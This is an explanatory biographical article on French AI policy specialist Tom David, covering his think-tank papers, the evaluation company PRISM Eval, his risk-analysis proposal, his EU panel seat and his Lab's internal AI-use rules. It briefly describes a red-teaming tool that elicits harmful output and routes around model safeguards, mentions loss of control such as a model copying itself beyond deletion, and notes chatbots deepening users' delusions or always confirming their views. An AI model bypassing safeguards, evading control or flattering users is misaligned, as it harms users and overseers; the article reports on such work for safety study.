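# Tom David: career from French security policy to PRISM Eval and AI governance

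## How did Tom David come to work on AI safety?

Tom David is a French specialist in AI policy. He heads the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French organisation he co-founded to promote international cooperation on the security and control of AI. He also sits on the scientific panel that helps the European Union apply its AI Act, and he co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris company that tests the safety of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

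All of this work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, including some they weren't specifically trained to do. Older AI systems did one thing, such as playing chess or finding tumours in scans. A large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and through this it becomes able to translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry. This breadth makes a language model harder to test than a chess program, because its maker has no complete list of what it can do.

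Safety evaluators test AI models before or after release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. They also measure robustness, meaning how well a model keeps to its safety rules when someone tries to make it break them. Some evaluators worry most about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This would happen, for example, if a program copied itself from machine to machine faster than anyone could delete it.

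### From public security to AI

David came to AI safety from outside computing. He has a degree in social sciences from the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon, one of the selective state schools that train French researchers and teachers, and his early jobs were in public security. He worked on security policy and crisis management, assisting the chief of staff of the Prefect of Yonne, the central government's representative in a largely rural department south-east of Paris. He also worked in the research and strategy department of CREOGN, the research centre at the officers' college of the Gendarmerie nationale, the military force that polices the French countryside and small towns.

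These details come from Institut Montaigne's *Tom David*, his biography page at the think tank that later employed him. They also appear in Knowledge4Policy's *Tom David*, a profile on a European Commission site where policy specialists register themselves, and in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*, the page for his current affiliation at Oxford. The three texts are so similar that they probably come from David's own account. None of them includes a date for the degree or either job, and the order of the two jobs is unclear.

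David seems to have come to AI safety through EffiSciences, a French non-profit that he helped to start in January 2022, while he was a student. It tries to direct scientific research towards the century's most pressing problems. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet (2023) reported in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* that by June 2023 it had four employees and about 20 volunteers, working on AI safety, biological risks and climate change.

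Sources differ on how central David was to founding the association. His Commission profile credits him with a "pivotal role", while Institut Montaigne says only that he "contributed to launching" it. The milder wording is safer to rely on. David used it himself in a 2024 funding request on Manifund, a site where charitable projects look for donors. Dana and colleagues thank him as one of five people who helped them write their post, but they don't list the founders. Another of the five, Jérémy Andréoletti, does call himself a co-founder in his forum profile, under the name Jeremy A, and is now head of research at David's lab.

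EffiSciences' best-known product is ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), a residential training camp for people who want to work on AI safety. In the original version, two teachers took 16 to 20 trainees to a rented house in the countryside for ten days. The trainees spent about seven hours a day at first on technical work, which went as far as building a transformer (the design underlying today's language models) from scratch, and heard talks on AI risk in the evenings. The organisers thought the camp was useful for policy people too, because it taught them how the models work inside. It cost about €900 per person.

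Of the 36 people who attended the first two French camps, Dana and colleagues counted 16 as highly involved in the field afterwards. They estimated that each camp had brought the equivalent of 3.7 full-time people into AI safety who would not otherwise have come. This estimate deserves some caution because it is the organisers' own guess, published while they were raising money. The camps later spread beyond France. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) lists editions in Switzerland, Germany, Britain, Brazil, Colombia and Italy, and a later call from ML4Good added Canada and South Africa. David is connected to the association that started the camps, but there is no sign that he taught at one or ran one.

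His Oxford biography dates David's work on the security of general-purpose AI much earlier, "since GPT-2", the language model that OpenAI presented in February 2019. No dated work from those years has come to light. The earliest AI publication that mentions him appears to be from April 2023, and even EffiSciences began only in 2022. He may well have followed the subject as a student from 2019 onwards, but the evidence that he worked on it starts in 2023.

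### The papers at Institut Montaigne

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, David joined the digital programme of Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank whose members include Airbus, Google and Microsoft's French arm. He began as a research assistant and later became policy officer for technological foresight, which involves anticipating where a technology may lead. The promotion came between April 2023, when a colleague thanked him in print as a project assistant, and January 2024, when he had the new title. He says he also organised discussions there with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

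In the Manifund request, David listed himself as the author of one of the institute's articles, and described his role in two of its papers as a "contribution" to one and "participation" in the other. Milo Rignell, who led the institute's work on digital technology, is the sole author of both papers.

Rignell's first paper, Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (April 2023), proposed that Europe specialise in fixing the safety problems of AI systems. These systems learned from examples and not from rules, so their behaviour could change suddenly in new surroundings, and their makers could neither explain them nor reliably stop them from producing errors. The United States and China had a lead in AI that Europe could hardly close, and private investors had put $92 billion into the field in 2022, nearly 20 times as much as a decade earlier. But the EU was about to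 make safety a legal requirement for companies selling AI in its market, and France had strong mathematicians, an industry used to safety-critical engineering, and public supercomputers that had already trained one large language model, Bloom.

Ten recommendations followed, which Institut Montaigne's *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in English. Six concerned research:

- a call from the top of the state to bring leading AI researchers to France
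- a €100 million project to develop safe general-purpose systems, on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency
- a research hub on how to specify human preferences for AI
- European project status, to loosen the limits on state aid or to draw on about €1 billion of EU money
- two benchmarks for trustworthiness and performance
- public funding for AI courses only where they include a module on safety

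The other four concerned regulation. France should get general-purpose AI covered by the AI Act and promote the rules abroad. Its future AI regulator should run a trial audit, open a "sandbox" where companies could test new systems against the rules before release, and keep a database of AI failures.

The plan depends on customers and regulators insisting on safety, and on Europe being able to supply it. The second condition looks doubtful on the paper's own figures, since €100 million is about a thousandth of what private investors spent in one year.

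On 22 September 2023, David made a related argument about defence under his own name. The government's military programming law for 2024 to 2030 gave the armed forces €413 billion, with €10 billion for innovation, but contained little about general-purpose AI. In *AI & Foresight*, David (2023) asked what kind of innovation the €10 billion would buy.

David thought that trying to outrun competitors in AI was a bad choice for France, which would enter the race with fewer resources than the leaders. States, companies and individual executives were all racing one another. Developers can make a model more capable without making it robust, so those in a hurry leave robustness for later. Money already spent then makes it harder to change course, as happened with the Concorde airliner. David preferred to steer development towards a field where France had an advantage, such as safety.

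He then separated deliberate misuse from accidents. On misuse, he pointed out that governments tightly control access to enriched uranium and to laboratories with lethal pathogens, while anyone with a computer and a powerful AI model's files could run the model. He accepted that openness can be good if the models themselves are safe. On accidents, he warned against treating the absence of past disasters as proof of control. He argued that a model can reach a goal by means its developers never considered, and that nobody knows the upper limit of the damage, whereas a bomb or a pathogen has physical limits.

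The comparison with laboratories is the best part of the article, because it holds whatever one believes about future AI. Some of David's evidence is less precise. He wrote that researchers had used a drug-design model to create over 40,000 "new biochemical weapons", but these were candidate molecules on a computer, most of which nobody has ever made. He also mentioned his own institute's warning that falling behind in defence technology creates threats of its own, but didn't really answer it before concluding that joining the race looked like a losing strategy. A danger without a known limit is a reason to want the race to stop, but it doesn't obviously follow that one middle-sized country should stay out while the others continue.

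Rignell's second paper, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (Institut Montaigne, January 2024), dealt with this coordination problem. Rignell argued that no company or country has an interest in spending time on safety tests unless its competitors do the same. If several governments tested each model before its release, developers would take more care and face international pressure over an unacceptable result. At the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, leading companies had agreed to give a group of governments early access to their models for testing. France belonged to the group and was due to host a summit itself, but it had no national body to do the testing. Britain, the United States and Singapore had just announced one each.

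Rignell proposed first setting up an evaluation centre inside an existing organisation in the first half of 2024. He suggested LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which already had about 15 people evaluating AI. The centre would test the most advanced models, coordinate French work on technical standards and help companies comply with the AI Act. It would have 40 to 50 staff for evaluation and at least ten to help companies. Parliament would then pass an act creating an independent authority, which would take over the centre and also regulate general-purpose AI directly.

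His model was nuclear safety, where France had an independent regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate technical institute with €288 million. He insisted on independence because a government that wants its country to lead in AI has a motive to play down the risks.

### Did the note lead to the French AI safety institute?

David wrote in the Manifund request that this note "led to the creation of the French AI Safety Institute". If true, this would be the most important result of his time at the think tank, so the claim is worth checking.

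France's member of the international network of AI safety institutes is INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, after David had made his claim. He must therefore have meant its forerunner, an evaluation centre that LNE and Inria, the national research institute for computer science, agreed on 23 May 2024 to set up. LNE announced the agreement in *AI* (2024).

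| | Legal form | In charge | Power to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre proposed in January 2024 | Part of an existing body | LNE, with a network of public researchers | No |
| Authority proposed for later | Independent authority created by law | Independent of government | Yes |
| Centre agreed in May 2024 | Partnership between two bodies | LNE and Inria | None announced |
| INESIA, January 2025 | Grouping of four bodies, with no legal personality | The defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | No, it supports the regulator |

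The May 2024 centre closely matches Rignell's first step. It came within the six months he had asked for, involved the laboratory he had named and included general-purpose models among its targets. The think tank was also well placed to have an influence. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a mid-2024 overview by a writer working with the French government on AI governance, ranks Institut Montaigne as the leading think tank in the field and cites a post by Rignell on the centre's creation. Rignell had consulted an adviser to the president, the national AI coordinator and Fabien Le Voyer, then deputy director of Inria's AI programme.

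However, officials who were already planning a centre may have used those consultations to tell Rignell what was feasible. In early 2025 Le Voyer, by then the programme's director, said in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that Inria had been working on these topics with LNE and two other public bodies for more than a year, so the work began around the time of the note or earlier. France also had reasons to act that didn't depend on a think tank: its allies had institutes, it had a summit to host, and the AI Act would soon require technical expertise. Since LNE already evaluated AI systems, almost any French plan would have involved it.

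INESIA is further from what Rignell wanted. It brings together LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. LNE (2025) lists INESIA's tasks as evaluating AI models, securing advanced ones and supporting regulation. Campus France likewise describes a grouping of existing bodies without a new legal structure, which is consistent with Rignell's statement in the note that he did not want another public entity. But two arms of the government lead INESIA, the arrangement he had argued against for the eventual authority, and it has no regulatory powers of its own.

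So the note probably helped to shape the first step, but "led to" is too strong. David also had only a small part in the note. The institute thanked him in it as one of about 50 people who gave advice, which is consistent with his own word, "participation".

### Standards, Seoul and a request for money

Outside the think tank, David joined JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The committee writes the technical standards for the AI Act. The Act sets general duties, and most companies will in practice show that they comply by following the standards. Knowledge4Policy and David's funding request both mention his membership, but neither describes what he did there.

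By his own account, he went to South Korea in May 2024 for the AI Global Forum and the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, and talked to senior people about the risks of AI and the need for evaluation. He says he also gave a short presentation on the same theme at a Franco-Korean business meeting with the Korean trade ministry and the French ambassador. He does not claim to have negotiated anything.

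The next summit, renamed the AI Action Summit, was to be held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. People concerned about the gravest risks had reason to worry. *Introduction to French AI Policy* put the whole French AI safety community at about 20 people. In its view, none of the five envoys in charge of the summit's themes expected AI to pose a catastrophic risk in the coming years. It blamed this less on official hostility than on a shortage of people making the case.

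David wanted to help fill that gap. In 2024, a collaborator posted a funding request for him on Manifund to pay two people for six months to work with him on French AI governance before the summit. David said he was missing opportunities for lack of time, and that a small team would let him answer more requests from decision-makers and write more. By then he was also director of governance at PRISM Eval and a scholar in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

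Two people who did not know David left supportive comments on the funding request. Michael Chen thought the team seemed to have good experience of French AI governance. Austin Chen said he was relying on an acquaintance, Lucie, who had strongly endorsed David's earlier work. The text of the request does not include an amount raised. A second funder was still considering an application at the time, and it is unknown whether either source ever paid for the two posts.

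## What is PRISM Eval, and what was his part in it?

PRISM Eval, the Paris company David co-founded, was founded in 2024, according to *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*, in the AI trade publication ActuIA. The company works on evaluation, interpretability (finding out what inside a model produces its answers) and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend). MATS's *Nico Miailhe*, a profile of the company's chief executive, describes PRISM Eval as leading a new research field called "GenAI Cognitive Science". This is the start-up's own description, but it gives an idea of the approach, which is to study a model's behaviour roughly as a psychologist studies a person's.

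The usual way to test a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions. PRISM Eval's chief executive, Nicolas Miailhe, thinks this works badly for dangerous behaviour, and explained why in June 2026 on a podcast, Technology and Security's *Velocity Shock* (2026). A model's answers are partly random, so a tester who gets a bad answer once can't easily tell how often it will come back. He doubted that anyone could seriously establish whether a model has some behaviour by sending it 50 prewritten prompts. Miailhe, whose company sells measurements, also said that the right way to measure these systems is still an unsolved scientific question.

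PRISM Eval's main product, the Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET), tests whether someone can get a model to produce harmful output. PRISM Eval also produced the "new ranking" of AI system security that the French government announced in *France 2030* (2025) during the Paris summit. The ranking covered 25 models.

### Who founded it?

Miailhe came from policy, where he had started The Future Society, one of the first think tanks on AI policy, at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014 and run it until December 2023. *Nicolas Miailhe*, his page on the OECD's AI policy site, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of PRISM Eval. He meant the company to make money; Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Nicolas Miailhe* advertised a talk by him on founding a for-profit evaluation start-up.

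Quentin Feuillade-Montixi was also a co-founder, and he did much of the technical work. On his MATS alumni page (*Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*), he writes that he created the company's automated testing system and presented it at the Paris summit. He had no academic background, only a spell at the programming school 42, but he had gone through MATS in the winter of 2022–23 and then tested GPT-4 before its release for METR, an American evaluation group. On his forum profile (*Quentin FEUILLADE--MONTIXI*), he says he had also tested models independently for OpenAI and Anthropic, and he calls his method "model ethology", after the study of animal behaviour.

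The evidence that David was a founder is his own word, in the 2024 funding request and his Oxford biography, and nobody seems to dispute it. Pierre Peigné was clearly close to the group, since David thanks him for discussions in the summer of 2024 in the same sentence as Miailhe and Feuillade-Montixi, but there is no good evidence that he was a co-founder. Peigné has since worked with David's current organisation, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. *AI evaluation*, the website of a mathematician at Sorbonne University, lists him as a co-author of research connected with the Lab.

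David's work as director of governance is also unclear. In the Manifund request he gave the title but didn't describe the job. Under a separate heading, he listed his talks in South Korea, his seat on the European standards committee and a lecture on AI security at Sciences Po, the Paris political science university, so these weren't necessarily work for the company. The title suggests that he dealt with regulators and policymakers, which would suit his background. There is no sign that he helped build the testing tool.

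He had a commercial interest in the outcome of his policy work. When he argued for evaluation in Seoul in May 2024, he had either founded an evaluation company or was about to. Many people with no commercial interest were making the same argument, and it may well be right, but readers of his policy work from that year should know about the company.

### The summer at MATS

In the summer of 2024, David worked on governance and evaluation as a research scholar in the sixth MATS cohort. According to his Oxford biography, this was in Berkeley, California. The cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, according to MATS's page on another participant, *Sunishchal Dev*. At least four of the mentors specialised in governance.

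Miailhe was also a MATS mentor and may have been David's, but MATS doesn't record whom he mentored. David thanks him, along with several other people, only for "fascinating discussions" during the programme.

David published one idea from that summer in *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a short forum post. He had meant to develop it properly but ran out of time, so he told readers that it represented 30 to 60 minutes of work and asked for unfiltered criticism. The post is a sketch and shouldn't be judged as a finished method, but it shows how he was thinking about evaluation while he was at the company.

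Evaluators often ask whether a model can perform a particular task. David proposed breaking each task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities. To pick a lock, for example, a burglar has to know how locks work, have steady hands, and infer from a faint click what to try next. The inference is the cognitive part, and David thought evaluators should concentrate on cognitive capabilities when assessing AI.

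He set knowledge aside because it can't cause harm unless something processes it or acts on it. Physical capabilities can be dangerous, but he set them aside too because people can monitor and control them fairly easily. He focused on cognitive capabilities because almost every dangerous action requires some cognitive processing, so nearly all risks depend on them.

The claim about knowledge is the weakest. It holds if the AI system acts alone, but a chatbot's user can supply the thinking. A model that did little more than repeat instructions for making a pathogen could still be dangerous if a competent biologist used it. Feuillade-Montixi and his co-authors did treat knowledge as important in *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* (December 2024), arguing that safety depends on models either lacking harmful knowledge or reliably refusing to share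 it. David's scheme suits loss of control better, because there the system itself acts.

A difficulty remains even if one accepts the three-way split. For any dangerous task, it's hard to tell which cognitive capabilities are strictly necessary. Researchers could wait until a model performs the task and then study how it did so, but by then the danger has arrived. David wanted to do the analysis in advance, as follows:

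1. Draw up a list of potential risks.
2. Draw up a list of cognitive capabilities. Existing classifications have between 15 and 50.
3. Take each possible combination of capabilities and ask which of the risks it could enable, whatever knowledge or physical means that would also require.

David preferred to start from capabilities rather than start from a risk and ask which capabilities it requires, because he was worried about confirmation bias. Someone who starts from a cyberattack, for example, already has a picture of how it would happen and will tend to pick the capabilities that fit. Starting from a set of capabilities makes them think like an attacker who has been given a box of tools and wonders what they are good for, which gives them a better chance of finding a danger nobody had thought of. However, the list of risks in the first step brings some of the bias back, because a danger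 that isn't on the list is easy to miss, though David did allow for adding new risks as people discover them.

### How many combinations are there?

The problem with the plan is the number of combinations. Each capability is either included or left out, so a list of *n* capabilities gives 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, and each added capability roughly doubles the total.

| Capabilities on the list | All combinations | Combinations of at most three |
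|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,767 | 575 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 4,525 |
| 50 | about 1.13 quadrillion | 20,875 |

Judging every combination of 15 capabilities is feasible. At ten minutes per combination, one person would need a little over three years of full-time work, and a small team could finish within a year. Fifty capabilities are too many to judge this way, since even a computer that judged a million combinations per second would take about 36 years. These figures assume that a model either has a capability or lacks it. If evaluators graded each one as low, medium or high, even 15 capabilities would give more than 14 million profiles.

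David foresaw the problem, though he didn't give the numbers. He suggested using a dedicated research team, automating the analysis with AI systems, or dividing the work among AI safety researchers. He wrote that if the analysis still proved intractable, that would be a valuable finding because it would show how complex the problem is.

This last point isn't convincing. The quadrillion comes from counting the possible combinations of items in a list and has nothing to do with AI. A kitchen with 50 ingredients offers just as many combinations, yet people can still cook with them.

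They manage by ignoring nearly all of them, and evaluators could do the same. An extra capability rarely makes a system less able to do harm, so if planning and deception together are enough for some risk, then planning, deception and a good memory are enough too. Evaluators would only have to find the smallest dangerous combinations. If most of these contain three capabilities or fewer, the longest list yields 20,875 candidates, or about two years' work for one person. Finding the smallest combinations would also answer David's original question about which capabilities are strictly necessary. He suggested a less formal start, with the gravest risks, the capabilities most relevant to current systems, and the combinations that look most dangerous.

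### What would the results be for?

The main use David had in mind was early warning. Evaluators would measure each new model's cognitive capabilities and set thresholds for worrying combinations of them. A model that crossed a threshold would set off an alarm even if it couldn't yet carry out the dangerous task, perhaps because it lacked some knowledge. Developers and governments would then have time to react, which they don't have if the first sign of trouble is a model that can already do the task.

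He also briefly mentioned other uses. Developers might find capabilities they could safely reduce in training while keeping the functions they wanted. Evaluators could design tests for particular combinations, and researchers could better predict the capabilities of larger models.

All of this depends on measuring cognitive capabilities separately from everything else, and the post doesn't explain how to do that. Any test of planning needs a subject, so a model may fail because it plans badly or because it doesn't know the subject. Evaluators would need many different tests of each capability to tell which. Training a model to plan or reason less well would also weaken much of what customers pay for. The basic complaint, that a test comes late if it only detects a danger once it exists, still seems right.

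### The prize from the armed forces

The best outside evidence of PRISM Eval's standing is a prize from the French armed forces. On 30 April 2025, the company was one of two winners of a challenge on securing AI (Ministère des Armées, *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The Defence Innovation Agency ran the challenge with COMCYBER, the military's cyber defence command, to find ways to protect systems that contain AI and detect attacks on them. More than ten laboratories and companies, from start-ups to large groups, took part. The jury included organisers as well as experts from the ministry's AI agency and its procurement directorate.

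PRISM Eval won for BET. The ministry called the approach innovative and cited the wide range of attacks it could cover. The tests dealt with harmful content, leaks of sensitive information and ways around a model's safeguards. The ministry mentioned GenIAlly, its internal chatbot, as an example of a system built on such models, but did not say that PRISM Eval had tested it.

The other winner was CEA-List, a public research institute, which worked mainly on systems that classify images. One of its two tools, PyRAT, provides mathematical guarantees that changes too small to see won't cause errors in a neural network. The other, PARTICUL, gives new data a confidence score, which helps catch tampering that is easier to see.

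The prize shows that military specialists found the tool useful and new. It is weaker evidence that PRISM Eval could protect a model, because BET finds weaknesses and the company was still developing tools to defend against them. The ministry did not announce a contract or money with the award.

Nineteen months after David's 2023 article on defence innovation, the military's innovation agency gave a prize for AI security to a company he had helped to found. The ministry named only the company, but his Oxford biography says the agency and COMCYBER recognised "his work". This almost certainly refers to the same prize, and a co-founder can reasonably take some credit for it. But the jury was judging a piece of software, and Feuillade-Montixi is the one who says he created it.

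### Did David leave, and is the company still active?

David has probably left his post at PRISM Eval, though no departure date is public. His Oxford biography lists his current job at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab and mentions PRISM Eval only as a company he co-founded. Neither he nor the company appears to have explained the change, and he may still own part of the company.

Feuillade-Montixi has also moved on and is founding another company, WeaveMind, but Miailhe has stayed. The host of Technology and Security introduced him in June 2026 as the leader of PRISM Eval, and Manifund's *AGI Safety & Security Founder, and Governance pioneer*, a profile with donations from 2026, still lists him as its chief executive. He divides his time between PRISM Eval and AI Safety Connect, which he co-founded to bring governments and researchers together to discuss the safety of advanced AI, and which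 he launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. PRISM Eval therefore still had a chief executive in mid-2026, but it is unclear how many people worked there or how much testing they were doing.

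## What has he done since, and what does he argue?

David is now chief executive of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. According to his Oxford biography, the Lab studies the dangers of the most advanced models (including loss of control), ways to verify how dangerous a model is, and what could help governments coordinate.

These subjects address a gap in his 2023 article, which didn't explain what good it would do for France to stay out of the AI race if others carried on. An international agreement would solve that problem, but it would depend on verification, because governments are unlikely to hold back unless they can check that their rivals are doing the same.

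The Lab is a non-profit. Its entry on the French job site makesense, *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab*, gives an address in Puteaux, just west of Paris, and classes it as part of the "social and solidarity economy", the French category for associations, cooperatives and similar bodies that limit their profits. Neither this entry nor David's biography gives a founding date. He probably started the Lab after the summer of 2024, when he was busy with PRISM Eval and MATS, and it was running by 2026, when he published some of its internal rules.

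Some of the Lab's staff, including its head of research, Andréoletti, come from the circle David belonged to as a student. Segerie (2026), who designed the ML4Good curriculum, lists the Lab among the employers of people who came through ML4Good or CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

The Lab's aims are clearer than its results. There is no known full report by the Lab on loss of control, verification or coordination, and makesense had received no measure of the Lab's impact. The best evidence of what David thinks now is two forum posts from 2026, one about a new AI model and the other about how the Lab's staff use AI.

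In the Lab's short name, GPAI Policy Lab, GPAI means general-purpose AI, as it does in EU law. GPAI is also the abbreviation for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. According to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), fourteen countries and the European Union founded the partnership on 15 June 2020 to support the responsible development and use of AI. David's biographies list no role in the partnership.

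David also has two smaller roles, as a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and as an adviser to the programme committee on AI for Global Security at the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP).

### The seat on the EU panel

David's most official position is on the AI Act Scientific Panel. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI under the Act.

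According to the European Commission, the panel's main tasks are to alert the AI Office to systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and help the authorities that police the market. The panel is advisory, so it can warn the AI Office about a model but can't order a company to change or withdraw it.

Members serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. They sit in a personal capacity, so David represents neither France nor his Lab. The Commission accepted at most three nationals of any one country, and the other two from France are Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist. Most members work at universities. David, who has a social science degree and runs a non-profit, is a less typical choice, though the Commission also recruited from civil society and independent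 research.

The Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interest along with their biographies. David's declaration matters because the panel advises on how to evaluate AI models, and he co-founded a company that sells evaluations.

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The agenda also covered monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. The Commission hasn't said which members attended, so David may not have been there. The subject he works on was getting much more official attention in Europe than it had two years earlier, when he was trying to raise money to get it heard in France.

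### How big a leap was Claude Mythos?

One of David's 2026 posts was about Claude Mythos, a large language model from Anthropic. The company announced a preview version on 7 April. It described the model as its most capable and reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best, Claude Opus 4.6.

Claims that the model had 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and cost $10 billion to train had spread widely online. David found no identifiable source for either figure. They could still be true, but they aren't reliable enough to support an argument. Checks like this are useful in AI policy because the EU considers how much computing power was used in training when deciding which models need closer supervision.

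David also pointed out that Anthropic had updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and removed its threat models for radiological and nuclear weapons. According to his Oxford biography, he is particularly interested in these risks, along with chemical and biological ones.

He judged that Mythos was a significant leap in hacking but in line with previous models. When abilities are growing quickly, a new model can be much better than the last one and still be about where the trend predicted.

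The British government's testers, the AI Security Institute, first reached a similar view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on challenges where a model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It called the model a step up at a time when performance was already improving rapidly.

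Later figures from the same institute are evidence against the "in line" part. The institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute couldn't yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Either way, Mythos was above the earlier trend on this measure, so David seems to have been right that it was a leap but too cautious in calling it "in line" with the trend.

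### The Lab's rules for using AI

David expects AI to keep improving, and he worries about what this will do to the people who use it every day. In 2026 he published *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, the first version of the GPAI Policy Lab's internal rules, translated from French. "Cognitive integrity" means roughly the ability to reason and judge for oneself.

The Lab's staff use AI daily on many tasks, and David doesn't want them to stop. He worries that they could gradually lose the judgement their work depends on. He doubts willpower is enough to prevent this, because the change can be subtle and people often don't notice it. A specific written rule helps because people can tell when they are breaking it.

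There are four restrictions:

| Staff should not | Acceptable uses | Uses to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate value judgements to AI | Asking how different schools of thought would approach a dilemma, or what the likely objections to a position are | Asking whether to publish a note or who is right in a disagreement; citing an AI's answer to settle a dispute in the team |
| Use AI at work to manage emotions or relationships, or for metaphysical conversation | Asking for a clearer or more diplomatic wording of something they have already thought through | Asking whether they are right to be annoyed with a colleague; venting; sending an AI's wording without checking that they mean it |
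| Spend more than 90 minutes with AI on one high-stakes topic without talking to a human | Two hours of debugging or layout, since the limit doesn't apply to mechanical tasks | Several hours of reflection without talking to anyone |
| Turn to AI first for reasoning and analysis | Working out a plan and arguments alone, then using AI to test them; mechanical translation, formatting and research | Using AI to build an argument from scratch |

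The second and third restrictions respond partly to "AI psychosis", a loose name for cases in which people develop or deepen delusions while talking to a chatbot. David writes that this kind of drift begins in long, isolated sessions and most often takes hold in emotional or metaphysical conversations. He also thinks such conversations can replace ones that colleagues should be having with each other. The fourth restriction exists because someone who asks an AI first gets its framing of the problem along with its answer, and may never find out how they would have framed it themselves.

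The rules come with a list of warning signs. Staff should watch for these in themselves:

- difficulty in taking a position without consulting AI first
- turning to AI by default before talking to anyone else
- needing an immediate answer, and discomfort with uncertainty or with thinking alone for long
- a feeling that AI always confirms their intuitions, when no recent exchange has changed their mind or raised an objection they hadn't already thought of

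The team watches for two more signs. One is colleagues citing an AI as an authority in meetings. The other is people becoming worse at defending their written work aloud while the work itself stays as good or improves. This second sign is probably the most useful in the policy. A manager who only reads the reports would see nothing wrong, but a few questions in a meeting are enough to check.

People who notice a sign in themselves should stop using AI for the task, continue it on their own, and then tell a colleague or manager. If they see it in a colleague, they should tell that person directly and informally. The team discusses the problem at a meeting if it persists or affects several people.

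### Is it worth being this careful?

David's main argument is that a policy that is somewhat too cautious will do less harm, on average, than one that isn't cautious enough. If he is worrying too much, his staff lose some time and convenience, but if he is right and does nothing, an organisation that exists to give good advice about AI gets worse at it, perhaps without anyone there noticing.

The argument is reasonable for a small research group, but David doesn't quantify either the danger of using AI or the help lost by limiting it, and both may change. He expects the danger to grow as models improve. The loss should grow too, because better models offer more help. An organisation that limits its use of AI could also fall behind the companies it is trying to keep up with. The Lab's rules avoid much of this loss by not restricting AI for mechanical work and by letting staff test their arguments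 with it once they have formed them.

David says the policy is based on a mixture of extrapolation, internal discussions and some empirical evidence. Others in France share the general worry about delegating thinking to AI. A commission that included psychiatrists, working with CIANum, the French advisory council on AI and digital technology, treated it as a documented risk, especially for minors. It is less clear how far this risk applies to trained analysts, who learned to reason before they had chatbots.

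He published the rules to get criticism, and asked whether they were too broad, too narrow or aimed at the wrong thing. Some readers simply approved, and one thought other organisations could use them as a template. Another already had a stricter personal rule, which was to write every word and line of code unaided and use AI only as a "smart book" to look up details.

Other readers thought the Lab was giving up something valuable. One objected to the ban on venting. David had written that venting to an AI at best gets rid of a problem without solving it, and at worst prevents a conversation the team needed to have. The reader replied that people often speak more constructively to a colleague after complaining to someone uninvolved, and that a small team may have no such person when everyone has an opinion on a decision. The reader added that an AI may even suggest a kinder interpretation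 of what the colleague did.

This is a good objection, and David doesn't appear to have answered it. Whether venting replaces a conversation or prepares for one probably depends on the person. A narrower rule could allow venting if the person then talks to the colleague. A similar comment described two friends who kept talking past each other. One of them, with the other's permission, gave the exchange to Claude and asked where the misunderstanding was, and the answer helped.

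One practical objection to the 90-minute limit was that a writer can easily need longer to draft something, ask an AI to criticise it, and correct the faults, repeating this until the argument holds up. This process saves human readers from wasting time on obvious mistakes. The limit does let a writer continue after talking to a colleague, but that means interrupting the colleague earlier, which the writer was trying to avoid. David doesn't seem to have replied to this objection either, and he gave no particular reason for choosing 90 minutes over one hour or three.

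One reader was also unsure what counts as turning to AI first. To this reader, asking AI how to think about a subject seemed bad unless the subject is completely unfamiliar, but giving it a pile of half-formed thoughts for suggestions, or asking it for recent papers on a factual claim, seemed potentially fine. The Lab allows research as a mechanical task, so looking for papers is probably acceptable. Sharing half-formed thoughts is a harder case, because the person has started thinking but doesn't yet have the plan and arguments that David wants to see first.

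Readers also disagreed about AI-assisted writing. One found that it made everything hedged and boring, and that the finished piece drifted from the original point even when the writer made every edit. Another said it depends on the method, and described ignoring about 95% of what the AI wrote and keeping a few good ideas.

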